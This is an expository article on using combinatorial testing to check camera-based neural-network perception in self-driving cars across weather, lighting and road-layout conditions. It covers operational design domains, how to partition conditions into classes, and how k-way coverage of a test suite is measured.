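# Combinatorial testing of neural network perception across weather, lighting and road layout

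## Camera-based driving systems and the conditions they must handle

Combinatorial testing is a method for choosing tests when a system must work under more combinations of conditions than anyone can try. The tester lists the conditions, splits each into a few classes, and chooses tests so that every small combination of classes, such as every pair or every triple, appears in at least one test. The method comes from hardware and software engineering. Since about 2018, researchers have applied it to the part of a self-driving car that interprets camera images. This part is a neural network rather than a program written line by line, and the conditions it must handle include rain, darkness and the shape of the road.

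### From a camera image to a statement about the scene

Driving software has traditionally been a chain of modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it, a perception module detects and classifies objects in the sensor data, finds the drivable area, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a trajectory, and a control layer turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In a camera-based system, the perception module takes in images and typically outputs a rectangle around each detected object, with a class name, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A single camera can also support other outputs. *Single-Eye View* (2026) presents a package that uses video from one camera to produce detected objects, an outline of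 the road, a depth estimate for each pixel and predicted trajectories.

A neural network now does most of this work. It receives an image as a long list of numbers and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and sends the sum through an activation function. One of the most popular, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs feed three units with the weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1), and all biases are zero. The input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1, so the layer passes on 1, 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0), the layer passes on 4, 0 and 0. A network that classifies picks the label whose unit in the last layer has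 the largest value. A detector in a car does the same kind of arithmetic with millions of weights.

A training program sets the network's weights using images that people have labelled, for instance by drawing a box round every pedestrian and car. The weights start as random numbers. The program runs the network on a batch of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the labels. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. After many repetitions, the network reproduces the labels on the training images and, ideally, gives correct answers on new ones. This procedure does not ensure that the network detects pedestrians by the features a person would use. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on sunlit pavements, the output may come to depend partly on the pavement or the sunlight.

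### Input, correct answer, verdict

A test of a perception function consists of an input, the correct answer for that input, and a verdict. For a pedestrian detector, the input is an image and the correct answer is a set of boxes that a person drew or a simulator supplied. An evaluation function compares the detector's output with these boxes to produce the verdict. A common rule accepts a detection if the class is right and the overlap between the detected box and the correct box is at least half of the area they jointly cover. Raising that threshold turns some passes into failures even though the image and the network stay the same, so the verdict also depends on the evaluation function.

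The same three parts take another form when the whole vehicle is tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines a test case as the initial state of the vehicle together with a sequence of states for the other moving objects. The vehicle responds with its own sequence of states. An "oracle", the testers' word for whatever supplies the verdict, checks the resulting scenario for each property of interest, such as safety or a traffic rule. It returns "pass" or "fail" for each property, so one drive can pass on collisions and fail on the speed limit.

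### When there is no separate detector

Many driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that developers train one model, or several coupled ones, for the final driving behaviour instead of training perception and planning separately. A tester in 2026 therefore cannot assume that a car contains a detector that can be examined on its own. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single network. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and outputs written reasoning and a trajectory for roughly the next six seconds.

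Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems keep intermediate structure. Developers may use object detection only as an auxiliary task during training and then drop it, or they may keep it as a visible output while the car drives. If they keep it, a tester can still check whether the system detected a pedestrian. Waymo keeps such outputs in its system, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still produces explicit objects and road elements, partly so that software can check them during the drive. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo reports merging specialised modules into fewer, larger models. It rejects the pure pixels-to-steering design as a black box and uses a separate validation layer to check each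 trajectory that its driving model proposes.

A system that outputs only a trajectory has to be judged on that trajectory. The easiest way is open-loop evaluation, which measures how far the trajectory departs from the path a human driver took in a recorded drive. Guan and colleagues object that the recorded path is one driver's choice among several acceptable ones, and that the comparison cannot show whether the system would recover from its own mistakes. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system drive in a simulator that responds to it, but simulators differ from real roads. Typical closed-loop results are those NVIDIA reports for *Alpamayo-R1*, which are rates of driving errors rather than detection rates. Compared with a baseline that only predicts trajectories, it had a 35% lower rate of leaving the road and a 25% lower rate of close encounters.

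A network can pass a trajectory test without perceiving the scene correctly. If a car in fog drives straight past a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, and its network never registered the pedestrian, it would fail a detector test but pass a trajectory test, because driving straight ahead was correct. Guan and colleagues also warn that a jointly trained model may rely on the car's own speed or on the route signal and underuse the images, in which case a good trajectory in fog is poor evidence that the camera side coped with the fog. A detector test, however, counts a missed car even if it had no bearing on the drive, and detection scores may be only weakly related to good planning. Failures are also harder to trace in a single model than in a modular system. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, acknowledged this when he called the modular approach "so much easier to debug", in remarks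 quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Combinatorial testing still works for end-to-end driving systems, because the list of conditions to try ("rain, night, curve") does not depend on how the result is judged. However, it is harder to infer from the result how well perception worked. Perception is still often studied separately. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of work on the difference between simulated and real tests, includes 40 studies of camera perception. Among its studies of complete driving systems, 29 involve modular architectures and 8 involve end-to-end ones.

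### The operational design domain

The developer of a driving system specifies the conditions under which it is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD may include kinds of road, a range of speeds, weather and times of day, and often includes geographic limits. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Waymo's service in Austin began inside a fixed boundary, which the company widened as operating data confirmed that the system performed well in local traffic.

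The ODD determines which conditions to test. If it includes rain but excludes snow, a failure in drizzle counts against the system and a failure in a snowstorm does not. Weather and lighting account for much of the difficulty for cameras. Waymo, which also fits its cars with lidar and radar, says radar works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras. A system with only cameras has no other type of sensor to check them against.

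### Why code coverage says little about a network

How would anyone know that the tests inside an ODD are enough? For conventional software, engineers often answer by looking at the code. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute at least once, and branch coverage does the same for the outcomes of each "if". The most demanding criterion in common use, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), comes from aviation. It requires tests which show that every condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a decision that is true when a > 3 or b = 0, and c is also different from 4. Four tests suffice:

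| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision flips within each pair. Doing this for a whole aircraft program is slow. *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a NASA study estimating that MC/DC typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget.

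Statement coverage is a poor measure of how well a neural network has been tested, because the network runs nearly the same code whatever it does. The program multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, and one image runs practically every line. A network with random weights and a well-trained one of the same design therefore get the same statement coverage from any set of images, even though the random one cannot tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. The two differ only in their weights, which the trained network learned from data.

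Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also suits neural networks poorly. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) observe in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that full coverage is either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function. A smooth function such as tanh has no branches, so there is nothing to cover. With ReLU, each unit is a branch that is either on or off, so each additional unit doubles the number of conceivable on-off patterns. A network of 300 units, tiny by present standards, has 2^300 such patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

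A deeper reason, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that a unit in a neural network has no agreed meaning. In ordinary code, the conditions in an "if" statement describe situations the programmer had in mind, so a tester who covers them also covers a sensible division of the inputs. Researchers have proposed measures that count active units instead, known as neuron coverage, but NIST finds it far from clear that they have much to do with correctness or safety. Without a division of the inputs from the code, the tester has to make one directly.

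### Equivalence classes, and how many there are

In software testing, an equivalence class is a set of inputs on which the system behaves alike, so one test can stand for all of them. For example, a program that prices bus tickets might charge nothing below the age of 6, half fare from 6 to 17, and full fare from 18. Ages 9 and 14 belong to one class, so a tester who has tried 9 has little reason to try 14, though the boundaries (5 and 6, 17 and 18) deserve tests of their own. The tester can skip 14 because the specification sets the same fare for both ages, and the code presumably does the same with two comparisons. Cheng and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the safety standard for automotive electronics, highly recommends an analysis of equivalence classes for deriving test cases.

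Cheng and colleagues apply the idea to driving by letting experts name conditions, such as weather, landscape and partly hidden pedestrians, and by dividing each condition into classes. Each condition is then a dimension, and "rainy" is a value of the dimension weather. All scenes with the same value in every dimension form one scene class, which they call an equivalence class. Strictly, these are only candidate equivalence classes, because a trained network has no line of code at which "cloudy" turns into "rainy", unlike the bus program with its comparison at 18. Two rainy scenes that look alike to an engineer may lead the network to different answers.

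Even if one image could represent its whole scene class, there would be too many classes to test. Cheng and colleagues give the example of 20 dimensions with 3 values each, which produces 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, classes. Running one test per class at one test per second would take about 110 years. Ten dimensions would give a manageable 59,049 classes, but each further dimension triples the number. Finding or making the images is an even bigger problem than computing time. Cheng and colleagues describe producing images or videos that match a given scenario as largely semi-automatic and very laborious.

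### Covering small combinations instead

Cheng and colleagues borrow a solution from software testing, which is to cover all small combinations of values rather than every complete scene class. To cover pairs, a test suite needs rain with night somewhere, rain with a curve somewhere, and night with a curve somewhere, but it need not contain a rainy curve at night. Since every image has a value in every dimension, one image covers many pairs at once, which keeps the number of tests manageable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that covering pairs or triples gives less confidence than covering every scene class. How much less depends on whether failures come from a few conditions at a time. If a detector always fails on wet asphalt at night, a suite that covers pairs will expose the problem, but it may miss a failure that also requires a curve and an oncoming lorry.

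Combinatorial testing was developed in hardware testing, where each input is either true or false. The earliest driving application on NIST's list dates from 2017, when Rocklage and colleagues combined the movements of other traffic participants to generate scenarios for regression tests. In 2018, Klück and colleagues automatically converted an ontology (a structured description of the vehicle's surroundings) into combinations and then into simulated drives. The same year, Tuncali and colleagues used covering arrays (lists of tests that contain every combination of a chosen size) to look for problematic scenarios in a simulated vehicle with machine-learning components. Also in 2018, Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that generated combinations of conditions for a camera-based detector of cars ahead and then synthesised matching images. By 2020, Gladisch and colleagues had applied the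 method to existing image collections to find which combinations a dataset lacked and what data to collect next.

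## Dividing weather, lighting and road layout into classes

To say which conditions a test suite contains, a tester must be able to place every image in exactly one class. Cheng and colleagues define this with functions. They treat an image as a data point d. Each dimension is a function that takes d and returns one value from a finite list, for example "rainy" from the list for weather. With n dimensions, the functions together return n values:

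C(d) = (C₁(d), C₂(d), …, Cₙ(d))

Two images are equivalent, and so belong to the same scene class, if C returns the same values for both.

Their toy example replaces the image with three numbers, each at least 0 and below 3. Each function rounds one of the numbers down to 0, 1 or 2, which divides the space into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 boxes. For example, the points (2.4, 0.7, 2.1) and (2.9, 0.1, 2.5) belong to the box (2, 0, 2). The six data points in the example fall in only three boxes, so 24 are empty.

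A function must give every input exactly one value in each dimension. The classes then cover the whole data space without overlapping, so they form what mathematicians call a partition. An image without a value is left out of the count, and an image with two values is counted in two classes. A partition can still be useless for testing the neural network, for example if it sorts images by whether their file size is an even or odd number of bytes.

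### The Zwicky box

Modellers often write a partition down as a Zwicky box, a table with one row for each dimension and the alternatives beside it. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, give one for a scenario from the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. A child crosses the road in front of an approaching car at a junction with traffic lights. A domain expert chose seven dimensions for the surroundings and three for the vulnerable road user:

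| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | morning, day, evening, night | 4 |
| Haze or fog | no, yes | 2 |
| Street condition | dry, wet, icy and snow, among others | 5 |
| Sky | cloudy and clear, among others | 3 |
| Rain | no, yes | 2 |
| Reflection on road | no, yes | 2 |
| Shadow on road | no, yes | 2 |
| Type of road user | adult, child | 2 |
| Pose | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist | 3 |
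| Contrast with background | low, high | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 11,520 scene classes. Picking one value from each row produces an abstract test, such as a walking child with high contrast, by day, on a dry street under a cloudy sky, with a shadow but no fog, rain or reflection. Someone then has to find, film or render a matching image, which becomes the concrete test.

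Not all of the 11,520 classes can occur. Gladisch and colleagues add the constraint that a wet or icy street always reflects. In the form that Cheng and colleagues use for constraints, this becomes two clauses that must both hold:

(street ≠ wet or reflection = yes) and (street ≠ icy or reflection = yes)

Each of the five street conditions occurs in 2,304 classes, half of which (1,152) have no reflection. The constraint therefore removes 1,152 classes for wet streets and 1,152 for icy streets, leaving 9,216.

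Such a constraint makes a claim about the physical world that can be wrong. Gladisch and colleagues say they chose theirs only for illustration, and a damp road under a flat grey sky may well show no visible reflection. Since Cheng and colleagues require every data point to satisfy the constraints, a single photograph of such a road would refute the rule. The modeller would then have to drop it or define "reflection" so broadly that the photograph counts. Leaving a constraint out does less harm than including a false one, which removes scenes that the car will encounter. For example, the 9,216 classes still include rain on a dry street, which can occur when a shower begins. If that class really were impossible, the tester would only waste time searching for an image of it.

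Other constraints exclude scenes that exist but lie outside the ODD. In its specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), the British Standards Institution (BSI) gives the example of a system that may use motorways, but not in rain. BSI notes that a plain checklist has trouble capturing this dependency, because "motorway: yes" and "rain: yes" can each be correct while the combination is forbidden.

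### Where the dimensions come from

One expert can write a ten-row table, but for road layout Gladisch and colleagues needed two larger boxes, one for roads and one for lanes. The road box has 7 dimensions, such as type, shape and elevation, and 272,160 possible states. The lane box has 8 dimensions, such as width and the type and colour of the markings, and about 6.8 million possible states. Combined, they have about 1.8 × 10¹² states. Keeping the boxes separate until the last step lets specialists in different fields work on their own part.

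An ontology serves the same purpose in a more general form. It records kinds of things and how they relate. For example, a road has lanes, a lane has markings, and a marking may be solid or broken. Klück and colleagues' method automatically converts the ontology into a combinatorial input model, which lists dimensions and their values. A combinatorial tool then turns this model into abstract tests, which supply the settings for concrete simulated scenarios. Tao and colleagues (2019), whose work NIST lists among its examples, describe an industrial application that runs from building the ontology to executing the tests. Automatic conversion saves labour, but people still decide what goes into the ontology.

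ASAM (2025), an association that publishes standards for automotive simulation and testing, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025, which provides a modelling approach and shared exchange formats for ODDs. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the underlying model as having three top-level branches, for scenery, environment and dynamic objects, each of which can have several layers of more detailed attributes below it.

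Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong with the image rather than from a description of the road. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger adapted HAZOP, a method from the process industry, to computer vision. They divide the path of visual information into five locations: light sources, the medium (such as air), objects, the observer (the camera) and the algorithm. Each location has parameters, which for an object include texture, position and reflectance. Analysts combine each parameter with guide words, short expressions that prompt them to imagine deviations from the intended design. For instance, applying "more" to reflectance might suggest a shop window so reflective that a detector counts a pedestrian's reflection as a second pedestrian. Nine experts spent a year producing the resulting checklist, CV-HAZOP, which has more than 900 possible hazards.

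Zendel and colleagues call a well-defined challenge, such as all images that contain glare, an equivalence class. The hazards do not form a partition, because an image can contain both glare and motion blur. The usual fix is to make each hazard a separate dimension with the values "no" and "yes". For 900 hazards, this would produce 2⁹⁰⁰ scene classes, a number with 271 digits. A modeller therefore has to select a few dozen hazards at most, or group them. This makes the checklist more useful for finding forgotten dimensions than as a finished model.

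Standards for describing ODDs offer a third starting point. The current international one is ISO 34503, whose first edition, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), appeared in August 2023. It grew partly out of BSI's specification of 2020, known as PAS 1883. BSI has since turned that document into a guide for applying the ISO standard: BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) leaves out what the ISO text has superseded. The 2020 edition remains useful as an example because it spells out classes under each heading:

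| Aspect | Headings in ISO 34503 | Classes in BSI's 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall | five bands of rain and three of snow; optional wind bands from calm to hurricane force |
| Particles in the air | particulates | mist or fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, marine particles |
| Lighting | illumination | day, night or low ambient light, cloudiness, artificial light |
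| Road geometry | drivable area geometry | straight or curved; uphill, downhill or level; divided or undivided |
| Junctions | roundabout, intersection | five types of roundabout, each with or without signals; T-junction, Y-junction, staggered, crossroads, grade-separated |

These lists are not ready-made partitions either. An overcast night under street lamps fits three of BSI's four lighting headings, so a modeller has to split lighting into at least three dimensions: ambient light, cloud cover and artificial light. The same problem arises with BSI's seven road surface conditions (icy, flooded, mirage, snow, standing water, wet and contaminated, for example by leaves or oil), because a road can easily be both wet and covered in leaves. If the seven conditions are values of one dimension, such a road breaks the rule against having two values in the same dimension. Making each condition a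 separate yes-or-no dimension avoids this but creates 128 combinations, some of which need constraints.

ISO requires developers to analyse coverage by comparing their test scenarios with the ODD definition. It lets them choose the level of detail, so two companies can follow the same standard and count their scenes using quite different classes. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will include everything that occurs where the vehicle is deployed.

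### Scenes that do not fit

The definition is easy to satisfy on paper. The difficulties start when someone has to label real recordings.

If rain begins six seconds into a ten-second video, the video has both values of a dimension divided into "no rain" and "rain". If the system processes each frame separately and the verdict doesn't cover a whole drive, the modeller can treat single frames as the inputs, so that each input has only one value. Otherwise, the modeller can cut the recording where the rain starts or add a value such as "rain begins". The extra value keeps the transition in the test suite, which is worthwhile if the change itself might cause errors, for example as the first drops land on the lens.

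Rain also varies from place to place. BSI points out that it can change within seconds and within tens of metres, so it may be raining at the pedestrian but not at the car. Anyone specifying a rainfall intensity must therefore state the time interval and spatial scale, such as a one-minute average from a rain gauge. A one-minute average would give the ten-second video a single value, but that value might describe neither half of the video well. The scope of BSI's 2025 guide includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over time and space. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each with one value per attribute. Because sensors measure different values at different times and places, it introduces a "local operational domain", a single tuple from that set. In effect,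 this shrinks the input until each attribute has one value.

A road half covered in snow can break either requirement, depending on how the values are defined. If "snow" means that there is some snow and "dry" means that there is some dry surface, the image has two values. If each word refers to the entire surface, the image has none. The modeller can add a value "partly covered", describe the wheel tracks and the rest of the road in separate dimensions, or set a threshold, such as applying "snow" when at least a tenth of the visible road is white. Gladisch and colleagues similarly use a threshold of 50 pixels to decide whether a type of object is present in an image. Both thresholds are arbitrary, but two people who measure the same image will get the same answer, so each image gets a single value, as the definition of a function requires.

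An image with two pedestrians of different contrast does not fit the ten-dimension box above. If one wears a yellow coat and the other a grey one against a grey wall, the dimension "contrast with background" has two values for one image. It has no value for an empty street. Gladisch and colleagues avoid both problems by modelling a scenario with a single road user. For ordinary traffic, the modeller can test each pedestrian instead of each image, so that a photograph of two pedestrians supplies two inputs, each with its own verdict. The modeller can also record the lowest contrast of any pedestrian in the image, which gives a single value, but the verdict must then concern that pedestrian. Otherwise a detector could miss the person in yellow and find the one in grey, and the test would record a failure under "low contrast".

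If the only lighting values are "day" and "night", an image taken at dusk may get no value, or two labellers may give it different ones. In either case, the labelling is not a function from images to values. *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez) uses three values, with "dusk/dawn" in the middle. This helps, but it replaces one vague border with two. BSI defines the borders numerically, with day above 2,000 lux of ambient light, night below 1 lux, and everything between classed as low ambient light. The middle band is very wide and can include a tunnel at noon, so a tester who wants to separate tunnels from twilight needs another dimension, such as the height of the sun.

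The light level in lux also cannot be read reliably from the pixels, because a camera with automatic exposure brightens a dim scene. Strictly, the functions of Cheng and colleagues receive only the image, but in practice the tester must get the light level from a light meter, a clock or the simulator's settings and store it with the image.

A continuous quantity such as rain rate has no natural classes, so the modeller has to choose cut points. BSI's optional bands show how much depends on their exact wording. The bands "between 2.5 and 7.6" and "between 7.6 and 50" millimetres per hour both contain 7.6, and "below 2.5" for light rain also contains 0, which is no rain at all. The repair is to state which band owns each end point:

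| Class | BSI's band (mm per hour) | Repaired band |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | none | exactly 0 |
| Light | below 2.5 | above 0 and below 2.5 |
| Moderate | between 2.5 and 7.6 | from 2.5 to just below 7.6 |
| Heavy | between 7.6 and 50 | from 7.6 to just below 50 |
| Violent | between 50 and 100 | from 50 to 100 |
| Cloudburst | above 100 | above 100 |

The cloud cover classes also overlap. Meteorologists measure cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky, and BSI puts one okta under both "clear" and "partly cloudy". Its wind bands leave a gap instead, since calm ends at 0.2 metres per second and light air begins at 0.3, but BSI closes it by giving speeds to the nearest 0.1. Exact boundaries matter because software that computes coverage has to put a reading of exactly 7.6 in one class. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* likewise warns against "fuzzy" boundaries, since testers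 need clear ones to measure coverage precisely.

Some dimensions apply only to some scenes. Madala and colleagues treat the amount of rain as a property of the value "rainy", so dry scenes have no amount. To make the amount a separate dimension, the modeller adds the value "none" and a constraint that ties it to dry weather. Conditions that nobody listed, such as hail, also have no value, and whether they need one depends on how the developer wrote the ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) explains that a restrictive definition includes only what it names, while a permissive one includes everything it does not exclude. Unlisted hail is therefore out of scope under a restrictive definition and needs no test. If the definition is permissive, hail is in scope and the weather dimension needs a value "other", whose scenes will have little in common.

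### How finely to divide

Cut points also determine how much the scenes in a class differ. BSI's band for heavy rain runs from 7.6 to 50 millimetres per hour. A scene at 8 millimetres per hour probably looks more like one at 7, which is classed as moderate, than one at 45, which is also classed as heavy. Narrower bands make the scenes in a class more alike, which makes it more plausible that testing one scene is enough to represent the class.

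Dividing a quantity into finer steps increases the number of tests. Madala and colleagues give an example with three quantities in a simulator. Rainfall from 0 to 10 centimetres in steps of 0.5 gives 21 values, 0 to 20 pedestrians gives another 21, and speeds from 30 to 90 miles per hour in steps of 5 give 13. Testing every combination takes 21 × 21 × 13 = 5,733 tests. Rainfall steps of 2.5 centimetres would give 5 values and 1,365 tests, while steps of 0.25 would give 41 values and 11,193 tests, because each rainfall value is tested with every pedestrian count and speed. Even with coarse values, Madala and colleagues count 169,554,739,200 combinations for twelve factors in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking. Finer values also add tests when a suite has to cover only combinations of a few factors, but far fewer.

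*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) classifies environmental conditions very coarsely, using a short code. The letter D stands for systems that need dry conditions, and R for those that also accept rain and wet roads but not frost. The scheme ignores wind and temperature. It also assumes that a system able to use a type of road can handle the markings, edges and surfaces usual for it. This assumption is convenient for comparing products but unsuitable for testing, since the camera may fail to detect those markings. D and R also can't be used as values of one dimension, because every dry scene falls under both, so a tester would first have to separate dry scenes from wet ones.

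A coarse class can also combine conditions that the standard lists separately. BSI treats an ODD described in general terms as including all the specific conditions under those terms. An ODD that includes "roundabouts" therefore includes all five types, each with and without signals, for a total of ten kinds. If a test model has only the single value "roundabout", one image of a mini-roundabout without signals is enough to cover it, even though the developer has promised that the system can handle the other nine kinds.

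There is no formula for the right level of detail, but some cut points follow from the system's own limits. BSI's 2020 edition includes the ODD of the Capri project, a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. That ODD permitted rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, which lies inside BSI's heavy band, so a test labelled "heavy rain" could fall inside or outside the permitted conditions unless the modeller adds a cut at 10. In another of BSI's examples, a system lowers its maximum speed from 70 to 40 miles per hour when it rains, so the point at which it starts treating the weather as rain should also separate two classes.

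Other divisions come from experience. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (2024) divides descriptions of an ODD into seven "granularity orders", from an overall description of the domain down to increasingly detailed layers. The scheme arose because the same pattern of information repeatedly helped to explain unexpected test results. Gladisch and colleagues likewise expect models to grow as developers learn more. They add road friction to their road and lane model, with the values very low, low, normal and high, which raises the number of states fourfold to 7.4 × 10¹². The existing tests had no friction label, so they treat all of them as "normal". This may well be correct in a simulator, but someone would have to go back and check photographs from the road, in which friction is hard to see.

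### Fog in the scene, blur in the image

The dimensions so far describe the scene in front of the camera. Developers of vision systems also vary images directly, by adding noise or blur, changing the brightness or rotating the picture. Gladisch and colleagues distinguish this pixel-level variation from their own, which they call semantic. In the notation used above, a semantic dimension takes an image and returns a value, such as "fog", while a pixel transformation returns another image.

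Fog and a standard blur filter both make a pedestrian harder to see, but only fog's effect increases with distance. BSI recommends measuring fog by the meteorological optical range, the distance after which a beam of light retains 5% of its original strength. In uniform fog with a range of R metres, the share of light that survives a path of d metres is 0.05 raised to the power d/R. If R is 100, about 55% of the light from a pedestrian 20 metres away reaches the camera directly, but only about 9% from one at 80 metres. The blur filter averages each pixel with its neighbours in the same way across the whole picture, so it softens the edges of both pedestrians equally, while fog may hide the far one and leave the near one clearly visible.

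A blurred picture of a clear day therefore does not belong in the "fog" class, and darkening a midday photograph does not make it a night scene, since the sun's shadows remain and no headlights come on. Pixel transformations are useful for testing how stable the detector's output is for a given scene. They take little effort, and blurring leaves every pedestrian in place, so the correct boxes stay valid and the tester can compare the output before and after. Cheng and colleagues see the two kinds of variation as complementary, with combinatorial coverage ensuring that the important scene classes occur and robustness methods examining small changes within each class. Producing images for a semantic value takes more work, and Gladisch and colleagues add that a single value may require many images, especially for training.

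The two sometimes overlap. A smeared or badly focused lens blurs the real camera image, and Zendel and colleagues assign this to the observer in their model. "Lens: clean, smeared" is therefore a legitimate dimension, and a blur filter may imitate a smeared lens fairly well. Software can also imitate fog if it has the distance to every point in the picture, as a simulator does, and weakens each pixel accordingly. The altered image may then serve as a concrete test for "fog", provided someone has compared it with photographs of real fog.

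## What k-way coverage measures and how a test suite reaches it

Once every image has a value in each dimension, testers can measure which small combinations of values a suite contains. A k-way combination is one choice of values for k of the dimensions. "Rain, night" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and "rain, night, curve" is a 3-way combination, or triple. A combination is feasible if the constraints allow at least one scene that contains it. The k-way coverage of a suite is the share of feasible combinations that occur in at least one test:

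k-way coverage = feasible k-way combinations in the suite ÷ all feasible k-way combinations

To find the numerator, a program records which combinations appear in each image. An image labelled on n dimensions contains C(n, k) combinations ("n choose k"), the number of ways to pick k dimensions out of n. With six dimensions, each image contains C(6, 2) = 15 pairs and C(6, 3) = 20 triples. The program needs only the labels, so it can compute coverage before anyone runs the neural network.

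Coverage depends heavily on k. A toy example by Cheng and colleagues has three dimensions with three values each, which makes 27 boxes. Three data points lie in the box (2, 0, 2), two in (1, 1, 1) and one in (0, 2, 0). All 9 values occur, so 1-way coverage is 100%. Only 9 of the 27 possible pairs of values occur, so 2-way coverage is 33%, and only 3 of the 27 triples occur, so 3-way coverage is 11%. With three dimensions, a triple specifies a complete scene class, so 3-way coverage is the share of classes that contain a data point.

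A test suite with full k-way coverage is a covering array. In *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing*, Kampel (2024) writes this array as a table with one row per test and one column per dimension. Testers in the 1980s and early 1990s used stricter tables, such as orthogonal arrays, in which each k-way combination appears equally often. Those tables exist only for certain numbers of dimensions and values, but a covering array exists for any model without constraints, because the list of all possible scenes is itself a covering array.

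When constraints rule out some combinations, each row must be a valid test and the array must cover every valid combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. A rule excludes one combination of system, browser and network, which leaves 34 of the 36 configurations. Nine of these are enough to cover every pair. The rule excludes no pair, because any two of the three values in the excluded combination still occur together in some valid configuration.

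Two tools may report different coverage for the same suite because they define it differently. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, gives an example with four tests of four on/off variables, a, b, c and d. Only two of the six pairs of variables, b with d and c with d, appear in all four combinations of values, so "simple" 2-way coverage is 2/6, or 33%. Each of the other four pairs appears in at least two combinations, so the suite contains at least 16 of the 24 possible value pairs. By the definition used here, its coverage is at least 67%. Percentages from two reports are comparable only if both use the same definition.

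Qin and colleagues compared several coverage measures on 295,624 test suites for open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. They studied conventional software, so the result may not hold for a neural network that processes images.

### How many combinations there are

If each of n dimensions has v values and there are no constraints, the number of k-way combinations is

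C(n, k) · v^k

since there are C(n, k) ways to choose the dimensions and v^k ways to fill them. Constraints can only lower this number. For the 20 dimensions with 3 values each that produced almost 3.5 billion scene classes, there are 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairs and 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triples. Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 for the triples, which is an arithmetic slip: it is 1,140 × 9, with the factor for pairs.

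A suite needs far fewer tests than there are combinations to cover, since each scene contains 190 pairs. It still needs at least 9 tests to cover the pairs and 27 to cover the triples, because each scene contains only one combination of values for any given set of dimensions.

When dimensions have different numbers of values, one counts the k-way combinations by multiplying the numbers of values in each set of k dimensions and adding the products. This gives 323 pairs for the ten-row Zwicky box for the child at the junction. The rule about reflections removes two, "wet, no reflection" and "icy, no reflection", leaving 321, compared with 9,216 feasible scene classes. A suite needs at least 20 tests to contain all 321 pairs, because each of the five street conditions needs a separate test with each of the four times of day.

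### When one image per combination is not enough

A single picture of a rainy night is thin evidence about rainy nights. Cheng and colleagues therefore let experts give each value a whole-number weight, and they multiply the weights in a combination to get the number of images it needs. Suppose "rainy" has weight 3, "curvy" has weight 2 and "car ahead" has weight 1. Rain with a curve then needs 6 images, rain with a car ahead needs 3, and a curve with a car ahead needs 2. The weighted coverage is

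Σ min(images that contain c, images that c needs) ÷ Σ images that c needs

where both sums run over all feasible k-way combinations c. The minimum stops a surplus of easy images from making up for a shortage elsewhere. A hundred extra photographs of sunny motorways add nothing once those combinations have what they need.

If every value in the toy example has weight 2, each value needs two images for k = 1. The three values in each dimension have three, two and one data points. At most two count per value, so each dimension has 5 of the 6 it needs, and the three dimensions together have 15 of 18, or about 83%. For k = 2, each pair of values needs 2 × 2 = 4 images. The three occupied pairs in each plane have three, two and one data points, all of which count, so the total is 18 of 108, or about 17%. Without weights, the same six points gave 100% coverage for k = 1 and 33% for k = 2.

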